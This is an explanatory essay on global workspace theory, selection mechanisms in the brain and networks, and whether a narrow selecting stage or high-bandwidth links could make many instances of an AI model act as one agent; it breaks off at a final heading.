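# Global workspace broadcast as a serial bottleneck, and whether it could unify many AI instances

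## What global workspace theory says and why it is applied to AI instances

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind made of many separate processes can work as a whole. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, and neuroscientists have since developed it into a model of the brain. According to the theory, most mental work, such as recognising a face or keeping the body upright, happens in specialised processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. The contents they produce compete to enter the global workspace, which is shared and has limited capacity. One content wins at a time, and the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes, which can use it for their own work.

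In his 2025–2026 lecture course, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene uses the example of a driver who notices that the low-fuel light is on. A sensor in the car has also detected the low fuel, but the car uses that information only to turn on the light. In the driver, the information reaches many processes at once, so the driver can recall the last petrol station on the road, consider a detour, and mention the problem to a passenger.

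If the theory is right, a limited-capacity workspace coordinates parts that might seem to need many connections between them. This possibility has interested people who want many copies of an AI model to act together.

### From a speech program to a theory of mind

Baars borrowed the architecture from artificial intelligence. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. The US defence research agency ARPA wanted programs that could handle a vocabulary of 1,000 spoken words, and no single algorithm was good enough. Baars recalls in a Scientific American interview, *On Consciousness*, that the solution was to have many poor algorithms share their tentative results.

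Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe how this worked. Each small program had a condition, which specified when it could contribute, and an action. One program grouped sound segments into syllables, another proposed words that contained those syllables, and others tried to join words into phrases. Instead of calling one another directly, the programs wrote their hypotheses on a common database, the blackboard, where a new entry could trigger another program by meeting its condition. Rival hypotheses could stay on the blackboard together while evidence accumulated. If the sound left it unclear whether the speaker had said "till" or "tell", and "rings" or "brings", the blackboard could hold all four versions of "tell Bob rings". A separate scheduler estimated the usefulness of every waiting action, ran the most promising one, and then chose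 again. The finished system interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

Baars first made this design into a theory of consciousness in 1982 and described it in a book in 1988. *Baars (1988) quotes* (University at Buffalo, 2009) includes passages comparing the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access, and those that get it can broadcast a message to every other specialist able to understand it. Control passes from one specialist to another as the job changes, without a central executive assigning the work. The workspace is only the place where they exchange information.

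The theory was meant to explain why a brain with so much capacity would send anything through a channel with so little. Newman and Baars (1993) describe the brain's specialists as efficient, automatic and together immensely powerful, while the conscious system is serial, slow, prone to error and able to hold very little. They argue that the conscious system is useful because it can combine material from any of the specialists, each of which handles its own kind. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put the limit at one to four unrelated items in a conscious moment and suggest that this may be a biological trade-off for global access. They also concede that nobody has yet explained the limit satisfactorily. It therefore remains open whether the limited capacity helps to unify the material or only accompanies that unification.

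### The neuronal workspace

Ten years after Baars's book, *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposed how the brain could have a workspace without a central location for it. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons, scattered across the cortex but densest in prefrontal and parietal regions, that excite one another over long distances. These neurons are so thoroughly connected that one pattern of activity takes over and inhibits the rest, so only one workspace content can be active at a time. Local processors lack this wiring, so several representations can coexist in them.

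The model's first trial was a computer simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word in ink of a different colour and has to name the ink. Reading is the stronger habit, so the word gets in the way. The simulated network had direct connections from words and from ink colours to the naming responses, with the word connections stronger, and a set of workspace units above them. Higher units acted on lower ones by a gating rule:

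activity = sigmoid(A × F(D))

Here A is the weighted input that a unit receives from below or from its neighbours, D is the weighted input from higher levels, and the sigmoid function keeps the result between 0 and 1. F equals 1 when D is zero, and approaches 2 when D is strongly positive and 0 when D is strongly negative. The workspace can thus almost double a processor's input or almost cancel it.

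The network named colours and read words correctly without the workspace. The task then switched without warning to naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. The network made a run of errors, and workspace activity varied for about 30 trials until it settled on a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. From then on the network kept following one rule despite a stronger habit, which is a good part of what acting as a single agent requires. But it never had more than one response to give, so the simulation could not show whether a workspace keeps several ongoing activities from clashing.

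*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) widened the model into a general account. Systems for perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention share their contents through the workspace, which acts like a common communication protocol. A content becomes conscious when attention amplifies it into brain-wide activity, an event researchers now call ignition.

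### Access, experience and action

All of this concerns access to information. In *On A Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) distinguishes access-consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A content is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a given state. Dehaene and Naccache hold that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) classes this view as functionalism, which identifies consciousness with a role, and contrasts it with the view that consciousness is the biological phenomenon that fills the role.

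That dispute is about experience, and a similar one arises over unity. A system has unity of experience if its contents all belong to one point of view. It has unity of action if its parts carry out one plan at a time and suppress actions that conflict with it. A rowing crew has a good deal of unity of action, but nobody supposes that the rowers share an experience. Unity of action can be measured from outside, so it is easier to study than unity of experience and more useful to anyone who has to coordinate machines.

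### Four properties that come apart

The word "workspace" covers four properties that writers often fail to distinguish. Narrow capacity means the workspace holds few contents at any moment. One-at-a-time processing means it handles a single item while the others wait, which makes it a serial bottleneck. Broadcast means all receiving processes get the same content. Exclusive control of action means the system takes only the actions that the currently selected content calls for.

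*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* infers in a single step from limited capacity that experience is singular, unified and sequential. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* argues that because coherent dealings with the world require serial output, the brain needs a mechanism to select the most relevant information. These inferences may be sound, but each needs its own argument.

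Broadcast, narrow capacity and one-at-a-time processing can occur separately, as a restaurant shows. If a large screen shows every cook all forty open orders, the kitchen has broadcast without the other two properties, and two cooks may well start the same steak. If the screen is replaced with a rail that holds only four slips, and the cooks prepare all four orders at once, capacity is narrow but the work is still parallel. The cashier serves a long queue one customer at a time but broadcasts nothing.

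Next, suppose a loudspeaker calls out one order at a time to the whole kitchen, but each cook can continue with whatever is already in the pan. This kitchen has narrow capacity, one-at-a-time processing and broadcast, but it lacks unity of action. For that, it needs a rule that the latest order takes precedence and that everyone drops conflicting work. The rule could work even without the loudspeaker if a head chef controlled the only stove and told each cook only what the dish required.

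Actual systems are just as mixed. Hearsay-II's blackboard held many rival hypotheses that every program could access, while its scheduler ran one action at a time, so it combined shared access with a serial stage but had no narrow store. The 1998 neuronal model holds one content at a time and broadcasts it widely, but routine tasks bypass the workspace, and a change of content may shift attention without altering behaviour. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, describe IDA, a software agent that implements the theory and assigns sailors to new tours of duty. Several of its processing cycles can overlap, but they must pass through the workspace one at a time. IDA chooses its action in a step after the broadcast, and in their account well-practised actions skip both the competition and the broadcast.

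Stimuli that never reach the workspace can still activate the motor system. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which people pressed a key to indicate whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Another number, shown first and masked so that nobody consciously saw it, activated the motor cortex in line with the response it would have called for.

Unity of action therefore depends most on exclusive control, the property that the theory, as its founders state it, does least to provide. A broadcast gives every process the winning content, but some other mechanism has to stop the processes whose content lost from acting.

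### Instances of an AI model

Global workspace theory can readily be applied to AI because it describes how processes are organized rather than the tissue that carries them out. Dehaene treats conscious access as information processing that machines could implement, and he observes that in current machines one program may hold information that the others ignore. Similarly, one copy of a language model may hold information that the other copies don't use.

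A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. An operator can run many copies of the model at once, each on a different job. Each running copy is an instance. It has its own context, meaning the instructions, documents, messages and earlier output that it can currently draw on. Instances of one model share weights, and with them general knowledge, skills and habits. They do not automatically share context, so one instance's context may lack what another has just found or plans to do. For example, suppose two instances are working on the same program and one decides to rename a function. If the other's context doesn't include the change, it may write new code that calls the function by its old name. The program then breaks, even though both instances did their own work competently.

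Operators mostly link instances through text, in messages or shared files. Often an orchestrator, which is itself an instance or a program, assigns work to the others and combines their results. A latent channel instead passes a model's internal activations, or its cache of intermediate results, to another instance, and can carry far more information per second than text. To make a hundred instances behave as one agent, a developer could work on a higher-bandwidth link or on a stage that selects one plan for all of them to follow.

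The analogy with the brain is imperfect, though. Each of Baars's specialists does one kind of task, such as recognising faces, and makes no plans, while an AI instance is a generalist that plans by itself. An instance may even contain its own workspace, a possibility that Anthropic raised in July 2026 with its work on J-space, the set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. Uniting instances could therefore be more like uniting several people than uniting the parts of one brain.

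### The claims and what would count for them

One claim is that a human mind acts as one because of its selecting stage, where rival contents or plans compete and one wins. The conclusion drawn from this is that organisation matters more than bandwidth, the number of bits per second that a link carries, for uniting AI instances.

The inference from people to AI instances is weaker than it looks. A person has one mouth and one pair of hands, and may need a selecting stage for that reason alone, whereas a thousand instances can type into a thousand terminals. Broadcast could also unify AI instances even if global workspace theory is wrong about people. A ship's crew can follow a single plan after hearing a few spoken orders, however each sailor's mind works.

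The rival view is that unity needs dense connection. If parts exchange enough information quickly enough, the state of each depends from moment to moment on the states of all the others, and they stop being separate deciders. Over a low-bandwidth link, they remain separate and have to negotiate, however well their exchanges are organized. Integrated information theory takes a similar view of experience, tying consciousness to a highly integrated structure of causes and effects. The neuronal workspace model also gives the rival view some support, because in that model dense long-range wiring allows a single content to take over. A workspace with limited capacity may therefore still need a great many connections to select its content.

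Evidence can therefore distinguish the two views only when selection varies while connection stays the same, or the reverse. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, in some patients. If these patients still pursue one plan at a time, unity of action can survive the loss of most direct communication between the halves, which supports the claim about people. If each half acts independently, that supports the rival view, unless the cut also divided the selecting stage. Experiments with two simultaneous tasks instead address whether the bottleneck lies in response selection, the step that links a stimulus to the action it calls for. The location matters because a limit on perception alone would explain little about unity of action.

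With AI instances, an engineer can directly set both the bandwidth between them and how they are organised. If organisation is what matters, conflicting actions should fall sharply when the engineer keeps the bandwidth fixed and adds a stage that picks one plan and binds every instance to it. If dense connection matters instead, conflicts should fall when the organisation stays the same and the channel widens from short messages to internal activations. The result could also be mixed, with bandwidth mattering until the link can carry the plan and the relevant facts, and very little after that. Task scores are a poor guide because a team may score higher simply by making more attempts. Counting contradictory actions and checking whether an instance drops its own plan once another has won are more informative.

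## Design arguments for a narrow selecting stage, and against it

Neuroscientists and engineers have given four main reasons why a system of parallel parts might need a narrow selecting stage. An animal has only one body. Linking every part to every other takes a lot of wiring. A brain that can take up any task has to set up new paths from stimulus to response. And tasks that use the same representations interfere with one another, so they may have to run one at a time. These arguments can show what a narrow stage would be good for, but not that brains have one or that teams of AI instances should.

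### One body

When several systems need the same limited resource at once, something must determine which gets it. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this the selection problem and illustrate it with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or flee. Each behaviour has a salience, or urgency, that depends on external conditions, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as energy reserves. The systems behind the three behaviours can all be active at once, but they share one final motor path to the muscles.

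Besides favouring the highest salience, a good selection mechanism should let a system with a slight lead win quickly and completely, and keep the losers from distorting the winner's movements. It should also prevent dithering. For example, a hungry animal eats until its hunger drops below its thirst, then goes to drink. After a few sips its thirst drops below its hunger, so it could spend the day walking between the food and the water. Redgrave and colleagues suggest a feedback loop that boosts the current behaviour, so that a rival needs a clear margin to take over. A team of AI instances that reopened the choice of plan after every message would need something similar.

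None of this requires a single narrow stage. Most people can walk and chew gum at the same time because the legs and the jaw are separate outputs, and Redgrave and colleagues conclude that each output needs its own selection mechanism. They add higher levels of selection because some physically compatible movements are still a bad combination, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. In their scheme, the top level selects the general course of action, a middle level selects the movements that serve it, and the lowest level selects the pattern of muscle activity. Several selections can therefore happen at once, within limits set by the higher levels.

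Prescott reports in *Modelling Natural Intelligence* that jellyfish and their relatives largely lack specialised selection mechanisms. He thinks the arrival of animals with a left and a right side may have forced a central ganglion to evolve, mainly to resolve conflicts between peripheral systems.

AI instances have no common body, but they often share files, accounts and budgets. Programmers have long managed shared files with locks, which let only one process at a time change a file. A lock makes access to that file serial and leaves all other work parallel. It does not prevent clashes like the renamed function, where the conflicting changes can be in different files.

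### The wiring count

If each of n competing systems can inhibit every other, they need n(n − 1) links in total. If each instead has one link to a central selector and one back, they need 2n. Redgrave and colleagues take this comparison from earlier work by McFarland and by Snaith and Holland. With two competitors, the central selector needs more links, four against two, and with three, both designs need six. With 100 competitors, mutual inhibition needs 9,900 links and a central selector needs 200. Adding one more competitor then takes another 200 links with mutual inhibition and two with a central selector.

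Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, are such a selector. The nuclei receive input from almost the whole cortex. Their output cells fire continuously and inhibit the areas that produce movement, so they block every command by default. The basal ganglia lift the inhibition from the path of the most salient command and keep or increase it on the others. Drug experiments fit this account. When researchers removed the inhibition from a midbrain area that controls orienting movements, rats seemed unable to stop turning towards and trying to bite anything that touched their whiskers. When the basal ganglia cannot lift the inhibition from any path, the result is akinesia, a failure to start movements.

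This is a very pure form of exclusive control over action. A losing system's commands cannot reach the muscles, so it needs neither information about which system won nor a mechanism for yielding. The selector broadcasts no content and sends each system little more than a signal that allows or blocks its commands. The wiring argument therefore supports a selecting stage but not a global workspace.

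The count leaves out some of what a central selector needs. It can compare feeding with fleeing only if all the competitors express their salience in a common currency, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest using the overall intensity of firing in a group of neurons. The comparison also takes wiring. Redgrave and colleagues suppose that rival channels inhibit one another inside the basal ganglia, so the central design keeps some of the mutual inhibition but moves it to where the connections are short. They also think that a good deal of selection probably happens outside the basal ganglia, in local circuits all over the brain.

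A fixed order of priority is a simpler alternative. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of control in which higher layers could override lower ones but not the reverse. This worked well for robots with a few goals, but with more goals it became hard to decide in advance how to rank the layers. Adult vertebrates also seem to choose more flexibly than a fixed ranking would allow.

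In software, any number of instances can read a shared file without dedicated wires, so we should instead count the tokens they read (the word fragments that language models process). Suppose 100 instances each write a 200-token plan. If every instance reads all the other plans, they read 1.98 million tokens in total. If a selector reads the 100 plans and sends the best one to every instance, the total is 40,000.

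### Choice without a central selector

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued that the brain has no separate stage that decides on an action and passes the decision on. According to his 2007 affordance competition hypothesis, the brain prepares several possible actions at once, in the same regions that will guide the movement. Neurons for incompatible actions inhibit one another. Many other regions, including the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, bias the competition, and the choice is made when one action has suppressed the rest.

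Cisek and John Kalaska had earlier recorded from the premotor cortex of monkeys that could see two possible reach targets but did not yet know which was correct. Cells for both directions were active. When a cue identified the target, the cells for that direction stayed active and the others stopped firing. The monkeys' brains had evidently begun planning both reaches before deciding between them.

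The wiring argument is also limited, because distributed competition needs n(n − 1) links only if every system conflicts with every other. If each of 100 systems conflicts with just five, mutual inhibition takes 500 links. That is still more than the 200 a central selector needs, but many of the 500 may be short, since conflicting actions tend to use the same part of the body and nearby neurons can represent them. Redgrave and colleagues point to a different drawback of distributed selection. When selection emerges from circuits that also do other work, changing that work can alter the animal's choices, whereas engineers or evolution can improve a separate selector by itself.

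If Cisek is right, unity of action requires selection, but the selection doesn't have to happen in any particular place. Conflicting actions must still be able to suppress one another, directly or through a shared mechanism. For AI instances, this would mean giving each one a way to block others whose plans clash with its own. That takes more links than a central selector, but far fewer than connecting every instance to every other.

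### A router for arbitrary tasks

People can follow a new instruction, such as pressing a key with the right hand whenever a red square appears. To do this, the brain has to connect the regions that recognise red squares with those that move the right hand, then disconnect them when the task changes. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) models this switching with 21,000 simulated neurons and about 46 million connections.

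In the model, a stimulus such as a tone sends activity through several sensory layers. The last layer can hold the result for a few hundred milliseconds. It feeds the router, which contains a separate group of neurons for each pairing of stimulus and response. A router group responds strongly only if it also receives input from task-setting neurons, which represent the current instruction. Its activity then climbs to a threshold, and a burst in the motor neurons produces the response. The motor neurons then inhibit the sensory, router and task-setting neurons that took part, which allows another task to start.

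Zylberberg and colleagues then presented two stimuli in quick succession, each with its own response. The sensory layers processed both at once, but the task-setting neurons for the two tasks inhibited each other, so only one task at a time could use the router. The other stimulus waited in its sensory layer. Each millisecond cut from the interval between the stimuli added a millisecond to the second response time. This matches measurements in people, who almost never respond to two stimuli at the same moment. In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, Sigman and Dehaene (2006) found both responses within 150 milliseconds of each other in 0.8 percent of trials with simultaneous stimuli.

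Waiting could also destroy information. In some simulations, a distracting pattern (a mask) followed the second stimulus and made its trace fade sooner. With 50 milliseconds between the stimuli, the network responded correctly to the second in 49 percent of trials and did not respond to it in 47 percent. With 500 milliseconds between them, it responded correctly in 90 percent.

The simulation shows that a serial router would produce the delays seen in people. It does not show that a router has to be serial, because Zylberberg and colleagues built the inhibition into the model. They acknowledge that the inhibition is necessary only when tasks call for conflicting responses, as in the Stroop task, and that their two tasks did not conflict. They suggest that the brain may apply it everywhere as a precaution. Flexible routing can be parallel, as in a telephone exchange, which can connect any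 caller to any other and still carry thousands of calls at once.

They also suggest a reason that ties seriality more closely to flexibility. A router with separate neurons for every pairing of stimulus and response soon becomes impossibly large, since 1,000 stimuli and 1,000 responses make a million pairings. A real brain would have to represent each pairing as a pattern across neurons shared with other pairings, and two such patterns may not be readable when they are active together. For example, if a router has one neuron each for "red", "tone", "left hand" and "right hand", the same four neurons are active whether red calls for the left hand and the tone for the right, or the reverse. Handling one pairing at a time removes the ambiguity. This seems the better argument, but they did not test it, because each pairing in their model had its own neurons.

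In either version, the limit applies to tasks that go through the same router. Two AI instances each run the whole network on their own context, so one can follow an instruction without disturbing the path the other has set up.

### Tasks that share representations

The ambiguous router is one example of a wider problem, which *Multitasking versus multiplexing* (Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014) introduces with an experiment from 1975. People learned fairly easily to repeat spoken words aloud while typing out a written text. Reading a text aloud while typing dictated words was far harder, although both pairs of tasks used the ears, eyes, voice and hands. This is probably because repeating needs only representations of sound and copy-typing needs only representations of spelling, while reading aloud and taking dictation each need both kinds, for different words at the same time.

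Feng and colleagues doubt that a shortage of neurons limits people to one demanding task at a time, since the prefrontal cortex, which helps control such tasks, has about three billion of them. Their simulations put no limit on how many tasks the control system could switch on. They set the system's parameters for the best total performance, then looked at how many tasks it was best to run together. Even modest sharing between tasks cut that number steeply, and making the system larger hardly changed it.

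Musslick, Saxe and colleagues argue in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* that control makes people do demanding tasks one at a time because the tasks would otherwise interfere with each other. The usual account is that people are limited this way because the control system is itself a narrow stage. The interference comes from representations that tasks share, and the brain shares them because doing so speeds up learning. For example, a child who has learned the sounds of words by listening can use the same representations to speak, without relearning them.

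Petri and Musslick (2021), in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, put this argument into mathematical form. They treat a task as a line from an input, such as colour, to an output, such as speech. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. For example, naming ink colours aloud runs from colour to speech, and pressing a different key for each word runs from word to hand. These tasks share no input or output, but reading aloud links word to speech. When someone does both tasks at once, the habit of reading can make them say the written word instead of the ink colour.

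The most tasks a network can perform at once is the size of the largest set without a conflict. Petri and Musslick trained 400 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each, and accuracy dropped once the number of simultaneous tasks went above this maximum. The maximum grows linearly with the size of the network, which might suggest that a large brain has nothing to worry about. But it applies only to one particular set of tasks, or to very few sets, and the world seldom presents exactly those. For m tasks drawn at random, their estimate of the probability that none conflict is

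P(m) ≈ (1 − ⟨k²⟩ / 2E)^(m(m − 1)/2)

Here k is the number of other tasks with which a given task conflicts, ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square, and E is the number of conflicting pairs in the whole network. The exponent is the number of pairs among the m tasks. If conflicts are spread evenly, the fraction ⟨k²⟩ / 2E is just p, the proportion of all pairs that conflict, and the formula becomes

P(m) ≈ (1 − p)^(m(m − 1)/2)

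The probability that randomly chosen tasks are all compatible does not depend on the size of the network. If a fifth of all pairs conflict, it is 0.8 for two tasks, 0.51 for three, 0.11 for five, and about 1 in 23,000 for ten.

In some activities, such as juggling, one failure ruins everything. The expected number of successes is then m × P(m). If p is 0.2, that is 1 for a single task, 1.6 for two, 1.5 for three and 0.5 for five, so it is best to attempt two tasks, however large the network. When more than half of all pairs conflict, it is best to attempt one. Petri and Musslick analysed one set of networks in which p ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. This argument comes closer than the others to deriving a serial bottleneck from something more basic. If each task instead succeeds or fails independently, attempting more tasks keeps adding successes, but fewer each time, and network size still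 makes no difference.

Extra connections do not help either. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) considers networks with n inputs and n outputs, in which every input and output has d connections. It proves that every such network has some set of n tasks, all with different inputs and outputs, of which at most 9n/√d can run together without interference. With 10,000 connections each, that is at most 9 percent of the tasks. Some networks with few local clusters of connections do much better on small sets of tasks, and can always run at least half of such a set. In general, though, denser connection makes tasks share more of the network and so increases the need to run them in turn. This is evidence against the idea that dense connection could make selection unnecessary.

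These results depend on several assumptions. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) note in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, an earlier version of the work, that they treat interference as symmetric and all-or-none, whereas in a brain it can be one-sided and partial. Network size doesn't affect capacity only as long as the proportion of conflicting task pairs stays the same. If a growing network gives new tasks their own representations, that proportion falls and capacity rises, which may be what happens when driving or playing an instrument becomes automatic with practice. The estimate also assumes that tasks arrive at random. An orchestrator that chooses which jobs to run together can look for compatible ones and get closer to the maximum.

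Copies of an AI model mostly avoid this kind of interference because each has its own activations. An operator who wants one text read aloud and another transcribed can give the jobs to two instances. Conflicts then arise only where the instances' work overlaps, in a shared file or a joint decision. Running every job in sequence would lose most of the advantage of having many copies.

### Counting bits

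Even if instances can think in parallel, they need a common plan, and naming a plan takes far less information than copying contexts. Naming one of 1,024 plans that every instance already knows takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so copying a context of 100,000 tokens to another instance takes about 1.7 million bits. A good compressor could shrink this several times over, but it would still be far more than 10 bits. For a team of 100, sending everyone the number of the plan takes 1,000 bits, while sending everyone the contexts of all the others takes nearly 17 billion before compression.

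So limited bandwidth need not keep a team from following one plan. But the calculation assumes, among other things, that the team already shares a list of plans. An American football team can start a complicated play on a few words from the quarterback because the players have spent months learning the playbook, which gave them most of the information earlier through a much wider channel. Copies of one model share general knowledge, but that knowledge does not include a numbered list of plans for their current project. If the selector has to describe a new plan in 500 tokens, the message takes 8,500 bits, which is still 200 times less than the context.

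The instances also have to follow the selected plan. An instance that receives the number of the winning plan may still continue with its own, either because it misreads the message or because its context gives it reason to think the winning plan is mistaken. A developer could block actions by default, as the basal ganglia do, so that an instance can change shared files only after the selector approves. Sending the approval takes very few bits, but this design makes the whole team depend on the selector's judgement.

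How much bandwidth that judgement needs depends on the choice. Sometimes a single number per competitor is enough, as when the system with the most urgent need should win. At other times the right choice depends on facts scattered among the parts. Suppose two instances each hold a calendar with 1,024 slots and have to find one that is free in both. The answer takes 10 bits. One instance can send its whole calendar to the other, which takes 1,024 bits, but a score for how busy each calendar is would not be enough. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, any reliable method needs a number of bits proportional to the number of slots. A selecting stage may therefore need high-bandwidth inputs even if its output is small. The basal ganglia, which receive input from nearly the whole cortex, would fit that pattern.

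### Integrated information theory and dense connection

According to integrated information theory, a theory of experience that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, a short message that names a plan could not unify anything that matters. The theory starts from how strongly a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. A researcher then looks for the way of cutting the system into parts that weakens these constraints least. The amount lost at that cut is the integrated information, written Φ. If some cut loses nothing, Φ is zero and the parts do not form a single system.

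According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is greater than that of any system that overlaps it, whether larger or smaller. Two brains joined by a thin link would therefore remain two minds, because cutting the link would lose little compared with the integration inside each brain. If the link kept getting thicker, the Φ of the pair would at some point exceed that of either brain, and the two minds would become one. Under this theory, a wider channel is unlikely to unify AI instances, because Φ depends on causes and effects in the physical hardware, and Tononi and his colleagues hold that conventional computers have very little of it, whatever program they run.

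For unity of action, the theory gives less support to dense connection than it might seem to. In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output, so Φ is zero. Yet for any fixed number of steps, a large enough feedforward network can produce the same behaviour as a network with loops. Proponents of the theory accept this and conclude that only the network with loops would have experience, even though the two would behave alike. A system with no integration could therefore follow one plan at a time without error. High Φ also does not ensure coordinated behaviour, since a simple grid of interacting elements can have a high Φ without doing anything useful.

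A better argument for dense connection, at least for action, is speed. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase feel each other's pushes through the sofa and adjust many times a second. A selector that had to collect reports from both before choosing the next movement would be too slow, unless its links were fast and wide enough to carry the same detail. A short broadcast works best when a plan stays valid for some time and the parts can fill in the details themselves.

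## Arguments about joining many minds or AI instances into one agent

The parts of a brain develop together, but people and AI instances are complete agents before anyone tries to join them. Nobody has merged two people, so most arguments about joining whole minds are thought experiments.

### Merging two brains

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine linking two people's brains with artificial connections until each person can consciously recall anything the other knows. To estimate how many connections this would take, they look at the corpus callosum, where 200–250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. They think a merger would need a number of the same order, "probably at least millions". Implants at the time had far fewer connections. One that let a person control a robotic hand used 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants generally used about 20.

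The estimate is based only on an analogy. The size of the corpus callosum shows how many fibres connect the brain's hemispheres, but unity might need far fewer. Many of these fibres may serve other purposes, such as joining the left and right halves of the visual scene.

Their example of an economist who merges with a physicist is a better argument for a wide link. Suppose an economic phenomenon has a parallel in physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. In conversation, the physicist would have to explain the relevant physics, but neither of them knows which part is relevant. After a merger, the connection could occur to them without any explanation. A selecting stage could easily miss it, because such a stage passes on only what already seems important. However, the example is about what the pair can discover, and they could follow a single plan without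 ever noticing the parallel.

Sotala and Valpola expect a directly merged brain to have only one focus of conscious attention. They base this on the theory of biased competition, in which each area of the cortex can interpret its input in several ways and signals from other areas favour one interpretation. As a result, most areas represent the same object or event at any given time. Two brains joined by enough fibres would be drawn into a single competition. As in the neuronal workspace model, the selection happens through dense connections, so an experimenter could not easily remove them without losing the selection.

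Sotala and Valpola would prefer a mind that can attend to several things at once. They suggest reaching it through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. Each person would first learn to use one, probably over months or years, because the brain and the device have to learn to interpret each other's signals. The exocortex would gradually take over functions from the brain, and engineers would then connect it to other people's. In a biological brain, two conscious trains of thought would interfere with each other, for instance because neurons inhibit their neighbours, but an exocortex could keep their patterns of activity apart. Both trains of thought would use the same synaptic weights, the connection strengths that store long-term memory, so anything learned in one could be recalled in the other.

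Instances of a language model already have half of this design, since they share weights and have separate activations. But the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so what one instance learns stays in its context until someone passes it on or trains the model on it.

Even the full design would not guarantee unified action, because two trains of thought that share a memory could still choose conflicting actions. Sotala and Valpola expect merging to help minds trust each other and to stop them from leaving the work to others. But they also imagine two minds that merge to promote communism and might want to split after finding that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism.

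### Three hundred clones and one working memory

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at human speed or faster, but only if the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories. The limit is how fast a GPU can read from memory. In 2022, a GPU could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second, so a program had to use each number it fetched about a thousand times to keep the chip busy. One way to do this is to run many copies of the same network together, so that each fetched weight serves all of them. Cannell warns that too much sharing would produce an undesirable "hivemind".

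One reader took this to mean that 300 GPUs would run 300 clones, each thinking a different thought, and that something would repeatedly collapse them into one working-memory state. The reader called the single state "a giant constraint", doubted that 300 thoughts would then be worth much more than one, and asked why the same chips shouldn't run one mind 300 times faster instead. The reply was that the hardware would not allow it, because simulating one large brain uses each number fetched from memory only about once. The 300 chips would therefore spend most of their time idle, waiting for data from memory, and would run that brain at normal speed at best.

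A stage that keeps only one thought in 300 can still be useful if it keeps the right one, so the objection is less damaging than it sounds. If each clone independently has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The real figure would be lower because clones tend to make the same mistakes, and the stage must also be able to recognise a correct solution. Cannell's post does not require the collapse, since the agents could share long-term memory and still each have their own current thoughts.

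The reader was right to prefer one fast mind, if engineers could build it. It could do the clones' jobs in turn without needing to coordinate with anyone. It could also speed up long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, which clones cannot divide between them. The problem of uniting copies arises partly because current chips make parallel copies much cheaper than a single very fast mind.

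### Prediction markets inside a mind

In another online discussion, about whether a powerful AI would consist of many subagents, one participant suggested that the subagents could coordinate over limited bandwidth by running internal prediction markets. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. For example, a contract might pay 1 credit if a proposed repair makes a program pass its tests. If the contract costs 0.6 credits and a subagent has seen evidence that the repair will almost certainly work, it can expect to profit by buying. Its purchases raise the price, so the other subagents learn that the repair looks promising without reading the evidence.

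Such a market also rewards subagents for finding contradictions. If one subagent pays 0.7 credits for a contract that the repair will work, and another pays 0.5 for a contract that it will fail, a third can sell both contracts. It collects 1.2 credits and pays out 1, whether or not the repair works. Subagents with inconsistent beliefs lose credits this way, and therefore influence on the price.

The market replaces a central judge but not the selecting stage. Prices show which action the subagents expect to work best, but the system still needs a rule to take that action and block the others. A price visible to every subagent is also a very narrow kind of broadcast.

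Like the score for how busy a calendar is, a single price also leaves out details that subagents may need. Two subagents looking for a shared free slot among 1,024 would need a separate contract for each slot, or some other way to exchange the details. If the system always takes the action with the highest price, nobody finds out how the other actions would have turned out. Traders can then push down the price of a good action so that it isn't taken, and they lose no credits because its contracts are cancelled.

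A market might still do better than a central workspace that one subagent has taken over. Another participant in the discussion imagined a subsystem that keeps thinking about tiny details of nanotechnology long after they have stopped being useful, while the rest of the mind cannot take back control. If subsystems had to buy processing time with credits earned from good predictions, this one would eventually run out of credits.

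### Are copies of one model one agent?

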